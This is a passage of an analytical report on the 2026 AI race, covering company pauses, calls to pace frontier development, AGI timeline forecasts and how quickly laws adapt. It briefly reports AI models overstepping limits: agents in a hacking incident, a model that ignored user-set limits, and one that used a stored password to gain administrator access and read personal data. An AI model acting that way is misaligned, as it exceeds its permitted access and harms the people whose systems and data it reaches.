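| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer | New models came out on 1 and 22 September |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a new base model, disclosed in October | More than a month | Amodei announced a January start for the next model |
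| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model, announced on 30 November | At least six weeks, from November to January | |

The last two rows may describe the same delay. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei later cited both security and alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. If the delays are separate, they add up to at least ten weeks.

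The pauses had little visible effect on releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 no more than two months after the planned date for GPT-6.1. Rivals don't seem to have waited either. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's widest pause, but restricted access at first.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is small for societies making plans. If a company's time horizon normally doubled every four months and it made no progress at all for six weeks, its horizon on any later date would be about a fifth shorter than without the pause. Delaying pre-training should shorten the horizon by less than that, because staff can keep improving existing models and new chips keep arriving. In Gan's example, halving the share of computing power used for research lengthens the 18-month period by only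 about four months.

Commercial self-interest can explain much of this restraint. A model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had set, which would worry any business that gave the model access to company files. Anthropic also had reasons to act. According to NDTV, one of its models used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Better protection against theft also keeps Anthropic's main asset out of its competitors' hands.

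In all these cases, the company that slowed down received much of the benefit, so the 2026 pauses don't contradict the payoff table, which predicts too little restraint when the benefit goes mostly to others. Amodei says Anthropic has gone further and at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. The delay until January may be a better example of such a sacrifice than the earlier pauses, because Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. It also involves moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

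It is hard to tell what the pauses cost. OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn while Anthropic's kept growing. Customers may have punished OpenAI for holding back a model, or they may have disliked GPT-6.2, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He added, "Progress will still seem fast." Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, possibly beyond people's ability to understand and control it, and OpenAI's agents had shown in the Hugging Face attack how badly models could behave.

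He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators continuing access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked development. Democratic governments would then seek cooperation with authoritarian states, though it would be hard to check whether those states kept their promises.

Other executives responded within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised the same access for evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that companies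 sometimes slow down without an agreement, but it doesn't show that they slow down enough when the benefit goes to others.

A public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI progress. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The same paper notes critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Others saw Amodei's essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale.

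An executive can call for a slowdown out of self-interest and still be sincere, even while the company keeps racing. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Harris School article that a company can want rules for the whole industry because they would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the payoff table, both companies would vote for a binding rule to wait, but they would race without one.

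By the end of November, companies had done more to tighten their own safeguards than to coordinate how fast they developed AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced the January start and set out principles for legislation. Mathur reports that Anthropic had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. METR's investigation of Anthropic had shown that an outside group could examine a frontier developer closely.

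Coordination on speed had made much less progress. The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, does not limit the pace of development. In November, Amodei was still asking for measures to control the pace, this time through legislation.

### Would governments keep the race going?

If companies lost their commercial reasons to race, governments might still want them to. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Later that month the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, Axios reported. Those steps could build trust, but they don't limit what either side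 develops.

The payoff table also applies to countries, with two differences. A government may value military advantage more than any company values profit, which makes falling behind worse. Cheating is also harder to detect in another country's secret laboratories, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. They suggest that their results may apply to competition between the United States and China.

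Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would disappear in one to two years. It might last longer, because Chinese developers partly learn from American work and would have less new work to learn from. Still, politicians who think the lead is vital would soon feel pressure to end the slowdown.

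Public money could keep some frontier research going. If Anthropic still spends two-thirds of its computing budget on research, training and internal use, that work costs about $26 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, roughly NASA's budget. The US government could afford that if Congress chose to fund it.

If investors lost interest, a government that could fund AI development at its current level would find the growth much harder to afford. If spending rose 3.5-fold a year, in line with the recent growth of frontier training costs, it would reach about $320 billion a year after two years. Governments could help without covering the full cost, for example by guaranteeing loans or approving power plants quickly, but they would struggle to replace the $828 billion that five large companies planned to invest in 2026. National rivalry could keep AI improving after investors lost interest,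 but probably not at the present pace.

Public funding could even slow the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve the outcome, because private competitors may become more careful in response. But a government that feared losing to China would be more likely to fund a fast project than a cautious one.

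## How soon do forecasters expect the capabilities that matter?

Serious forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that such AI will arrive before 2028. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI of roughly that kind in 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A six-week pause adds about a ninth to the time left if the capability is a year away, and almost nothing if it is 25 years away.

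The institute's panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, and the dates below come from its question list of 26 July 2026. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports one result from the group's December 2024 survey.

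OpenAI's date is a target, while Anthropic's was a prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that prediction in testable form and judged it unlikely to come true. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave his estimate in an October interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Method | Date of forecast | Median, odds or target | Condition |
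|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder | Model and judgement | April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's own view) | None clearly stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Several extrapolations and a model | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | The same | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
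| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as the panel defines it | Judgement | April–May 2026 | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Judgement | April–May 2026 | 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | Combined predictions | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Combined predictions | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
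| AI Impacts | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Survey of over 1,000 researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 | None reported |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Company target | September 2026 | March 2028 | None |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | Company prediction | 2025 | Early 2027 | None |
| Hassabis | Human-level AI | Judgement | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | None |

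In August, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and made them conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

### Different events and conditions

Many of the earliest dates are for narrow events. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers. The panel's AGI has to outperform about nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The harder Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. For Hassabis, AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis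 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AGI may already be here under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers in which 22 per cent said it was.

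Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. Top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best human experts at virtually every mental task, which is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, apart from the panel's limit on cost. The AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert gives AGI only a 25 per cent chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century.

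The panel's condition hides some of the disagreement. Its median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 per cent, which happens around 2057. (This is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions.)

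The AI Futures Project's condition has the same effect on its forecast. Suppose the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50 per cent if nobody slows progress, and the chance that companies or governments slow it enough to prevent such AI is 30 per cent. The overall chance is then 35 per cent.

Some of the most alarming statements give the chance of something happening soon rather than a median date. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. A reasonable chance could be 10 per cent, so someone could agree with him and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

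### Trends against judgement

The panel's median forecasts for when METR's 80 per cent time horizon will reach eight hours are all later than its trend implies. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete in early 2027 at four months per doubling or autumn 2027 at seven. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

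The same experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.2 doublings, so a date of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than two years. The experts probably answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent, though they may have expected progress to slow abruptly.

Expert opinion also changes slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute twice asked its panel how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Their published AGI forecasts came before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic, so some of them might give earlier dates now.

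*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Many of the experts therefore gave dates much earlier or later than the median.

People who extrapolate still have to choose what to measure. In August the AI Futures Project gave most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. But if AI had made engineers only 1.04 times as fast, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, the gain would need 8.9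 doublings and the date would be spring 2030. Nobody has measured the starting speed-up well enough to rule out either value.

### How much depends on automated research

The AI Futures Project's November forecast relies heavily on METR's report. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up by October, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland and colleagues then estimated in six ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

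| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain acceleration | During 2027 |
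| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of these methods start from evidence about one company, Anthropic. Some use its employees' estimates, and others use METR's redacted report. The last method has a further weakness, because even the most aggressive version of the group's model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. If the model was that wrong about 2026, the few runs that happened to match the speed-up may be wrong about 2027 too.

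The first method gives 2027 without assuming any further acceleration, so a sceptic needs a reason beyond doubting that AI will speed up AI research even more. A sceptic could argue that present methods will stop producing progress. In the survey Playtech describes, 52 per cent of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery, and someone who believes that has little reason to extend current trends to AGI. A sceptic could also argue, as Naam does, that the trend measures the wrong thing because it is based on tasks that a computer can check.

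Mowshowitz accepts much of the same evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also disagree with each other. In comments on their August update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not narrowed, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning".

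### Extending the time-horizon trend

A simple extrapolation shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. At 80 per cent reliability, Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.1 hours, so a working year is 9.3 doublings away. The dates count from April 2026.

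| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (December 2027) | 27 months (July 2028) |
| 4 months | 28 months (August 2028) | 37 months (May 2029) |
| 7 months | 49 months (May 2030) | 65 months (September 2031) |

This isn't a forecast. METR's tasks at the time couldn't measure a time horizon much above 16 hours, and testing a 2,000-hour horizon would require year-long projects that a program could grade. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

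The starting point also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, 50 per cent horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on typical work inside AI companies. If the horizon on METR's tasks is 16 hours and doubles every four months, horizons would reach a working year in about 11 months for the easily checked tasks and in nearly three years for ordinary company work. Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google imply a much longer wait for the ordinary work.

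The trend may also slow down or speed up. Slower growth in computing power would push all these dates back, while faster automated research would bring them forward. The AI Futures Project expects progress to look exponential for a while and then speed up as AI approaches the automated coder milestone.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They regarded 2027 as the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

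They graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent in February, but the median over individual predictions was 84 per cent. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the grade mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction, while AI's help to researchers had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

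METR's report may have reversed the conclusion about research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, AI-driven acceleration is now five months ahead of the scenario. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Most other forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and revenue. The table uses Todd's figures and, for the Olympiad, those of the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

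| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% (2022) | It reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd himself: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd himself: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
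| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When will AI solve a major open problem in mathematics? | Researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster did worse. The last outcome is provisional because mathematicians may take years to verify the proof behind OpenAI's claim that its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

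Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. They were mostly wrong about fields where a computer can often check the answer. The panel defines AGI as doing well in every office job, including those that need judgement, so these mistakes are only weak evidence that 2050 is too late a forecast.

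Many forecasts have also been far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's forecast as a miss, along with Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code. Only one of the five settled forecasts on the site came true. But the site picks the predictions that get the most attention, which are likely to be worse than average.

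Amodei's forecast missed by a fairly small margin at his own company, where Claude wrote over 80 per cent of merged code by May 2026. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what AI company leaders promise in six months has tended to happen in six to 18. Nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts of AGI, which would require much more than writing code.

Forecasts can move later as well as earlier. At the end of 2024, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in about 2031. By July 2026 they expected it in October 2032, so it was still about six years away. Hassabis gave a range of five to ten years in December 2025, but two or three years in October 2026. He acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his statements may be partly advocacy.

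80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027", but Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody can score it fairly. Of the report's ten predictions for the previous year, Benaich judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

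### What if investment falls?

None of the forecasts in the first table models a fall in AI investment. The AI Futures Project comes closest, because it assumes that computing power and the number of researchers keep growing, but more slowly in later years. The group had not updated its figures for these inputs since December 2025, and in August one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, expected more investment than he had in December.

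Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Metaculus users may have allowed for a crash in their estimates, but the published medians don't isolate the effect of doing so. AI Impacts instead told respondents to its 2023 survey to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The omission matters little for forecasts of 2027, since most of the chips are already running or on order. It matters more for dates from about 2028, which include OpenAI's target and Kokotajlo's April date for the automated coder. A long fall in investment would make those dates too early, unless automated research made up for the missing chips.

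## How long do laws and institutions take to adapt?

If governments started drafting a law in January 2027, they would have at most a year to get it ready before the AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, took more than three years just to enter into force.

The policy lead time is the total time for several stages, and a law's entry into force is only one of them. Officials first have to notice a problem and draft rules, and a legislature has to pass them. Somebody then has to set up a regulator, which has to start using its powers.

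### The AI Act, stage by stage

Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The opening date of the AI Office, the Act's main regulator, comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*.

| Stage | What happened | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | EU leaders asked for a definition of high-risk AI | October 2020 | −7 |
| Drafting | The European Commission proposed the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
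| Passage | Parliament and Council reached a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| Passage | The Council gave final approval | May 2024 | 37 |
| Entry into force | The Act became law | August 2024 | 39 |
| Entry into force | The first bans applied | February 2025 | 45 |
| Entry into force | Duties for general-purpose models applied | August 2025 | 51 |
| Building a regulator | The AI Office opened | February 2024 | 34 |
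| Building a regulator | The Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 63 |
| First enforcement | The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers | August 2026 | 64 |
| Still to come | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | December 2027 | 79 |
| Still to come | Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 87 |

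The Council and Parliament spent most of the passage stage settling their own positions, which took the Council almost 20 months and Parliament 26, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*. They then reached a deal with each other in only six months.

ChatGPT was released 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Those 44 months are probably a fairer measure of how quickly the EU can react to a new kind of AI than the 63 months since the proposal.

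For high-risk systems, putting the law into practice will take longer than passing it. The duties for stand-alone systems will start 40 months after the Act entered into force. The EU postponed them by 16 months from August 2026, and postponed the duties for AI in products by a year. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made these changes, attributes the postponements to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU only gave itself more time and left the Act's underlying faults in place.

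The postponement took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, six days before the original deadline. The EU can evidently legislate quickly when it faces a deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't expect another delay. But high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using recruitment software released in 2027 for years without its developer having to comply.

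The AI Office has started to use its powers by asking some developers about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The article dates the requests to 29 August, but the lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. A group of campaigners and researchers was urging it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The requests are a necessary first step, but they don't yet show that the EU can make a developer change its behaviour.

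### Faster routes

Other governments have acted much faster, partly because they attempted less. The table shows the time from the first public text to the date the rules took effect or are due to take effect. For the EU, the end date is when the Commission could enforce them. The last column shows how many times AI's time horizon would double in each period if it doubled every four months.

| Measure | First public text | Effective date | Months | Doublings |
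|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | October 2022 | October 2022 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| China's rules for generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Minimum standards due by the end of January 2027 | 4 | 1 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 5–6 |
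| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 16 |

The export controls look almost instant because American officials had prepared them in private under powers they already had. Nvidia still got around them by designing slower chips for China that stayed just under the limits, and the Commerce Department took a year to close the gap. Officials can also loosen such controls quickly. Democrats in Congress have opened an investigation into the department's approval of chip sales to China, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

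China's internet regulator can issue rules without a vote in the national legislature. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, softened them after companies commented, and put the final version into effect that August. It has since regulated more specific products, including chatbots that imitate people, with rules that took effect in July 2026. This approach is quick because each set of rules covers a narrow subject and an existing agency enforces it. Democracies can copy those two features, but most couldn't give a regulator as much freedom as China does.

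California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It took effect 12 months after it was introduced, or 23 months after the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. WilmerHale notes that New York and Illinois then used SB 53 as a model for their own laws, which saved them some of the drafting.

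A law passed early may not last. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which would have required checks for discrimination in hiring, lending and housing. The state later repealed and replaced it.

The White House accord of September 2026 did not go through the legislature. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, each company agreed with the government to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet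 by the January date.

The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that missed these dates would face embarrassment but no fine. An earlier set of promises suggests that companies' support for such agreements can weaken. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and others made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and more companies joined later. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

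### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's early count gives them 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, five short of the 60 votes usually needed to bring a bill to a final vote there. To override a presidential veto, Democrats would need 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate if every member voted.

Trump has opposed binding AI safety rules, and his term runs until January 2029. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. It says bipartisan measures, such as protecting children online and controlling chip exports, have the best chance. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

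Congress can investigate companies much sooner than it can regulate them. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony. Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

The election also makes it less likely that a federal law will override the state laws. Even the outgoing Republican Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026). State attorneys general can also act under existing consumer-protection law, without waiting for legislatures to draft and pass new laws. Michigan's incoming attorney general has promised rules on the misuse of AI within his first 100 days.

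The president's AI policies remain in place, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). They include a June order for a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models before release. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new federal task force also has 120 days from 4 October, until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

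If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, American governments will probably have to deal with it mostly under existing laws and agreements.

### The pacing problem

Scholars of law and technology call the gap between technical and legal change the pacing problem. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. In a 2011 book that popularized the term, Gary Marchant and colleagues argued that the gap was growing because technology was speeding up while legislatures and regulators were slowing down.

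AI can improve a lot between agreement on a law and its enforcement. When EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, GPT-4's 50 per cent time horizon was about 3.5 minutes. By August 2026, when the Commission could first fine a developer under the resulting rules, Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. Companies also release new models faster than legislatures pass laws. GPT-6 came out 13 months after GPT-5. At that rate, California's law took about one model generation, New York's will have taken almost two, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models took nearly five.

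These comparisons can mislead, because a law doesn't become useless whenever AI gets better. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has argued that technical change requires new law only when it creates a particular problem, such as uncertainty about whether an old rule applies. A duty to report serious incidents is at least as useful for GPT-6 as for GPT-4.

Rules with numbers in them go out of date faster. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold relative to any fixed threshold every 17 months. The Commission can adjust the number without a new act of Parliament. Delegating such updates to a regulator is one of the standard remedies for the pacing problem, along with laws that expire unless the legislature renews them and voluntary standards like those in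 the White House accord.

Passing laws sooner also carries risks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem in AI an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

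CFG wants governments to hurry, but it also warns that the AI Act may be premature and could commit the EU to rules that don't fit how AI develops. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties partly supports this view, since the EU had set deadlines for standards that didn't exist. But the general-purpose rules came late by the same test, so one law can be too early in some parts and too late in others.

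### Do effects on society arrive later?

Lawmakers may have more time than these comparisons suggest, because a new capability affects most people only after organisations start using it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of better methods from product development, adoption by individuals and firms, and spread through the economy. They think the later stages will take decades.

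Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Factories gained little when they first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings, machines and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path because organisations change slowly and because dangerous uses, such as medical treatment, need extensive testing. They also argue that a high score on a professional exam is weak evidence that a system can do the profession's work.

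If they are right, a five-year lead time could be short enough for many laws. The available data give their argument mixed support.

Firms' use of AI is growing at a moderate pace. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures from the Census Bureau's business survey cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach half of all firms in a little under five years. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will reach half in just over three years. Older Census figures aren't comparable, because the bureau widened its question in late 2025 and the reported share jumped by more than half. The survey also doesn't distinguish between a firm that uses AI to write advertisements and one that has rebuilt its business around it.

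Individuals have taken up AI much faster than organisations. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Bengio and colleagues find that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, but estimate that adoption is below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that user counts don't measure how much people use AI, since someone who asks for one recipe a week is counted. Still, widespread use can cause some problems, such as cheating at school or emotional dependence on chatbots, before any organisation has reorganised its work.

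*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare jobs by how much of their work AI can do. By mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. An August 2026 update found a gap of 19 per cent but no widespread displacement of workers.

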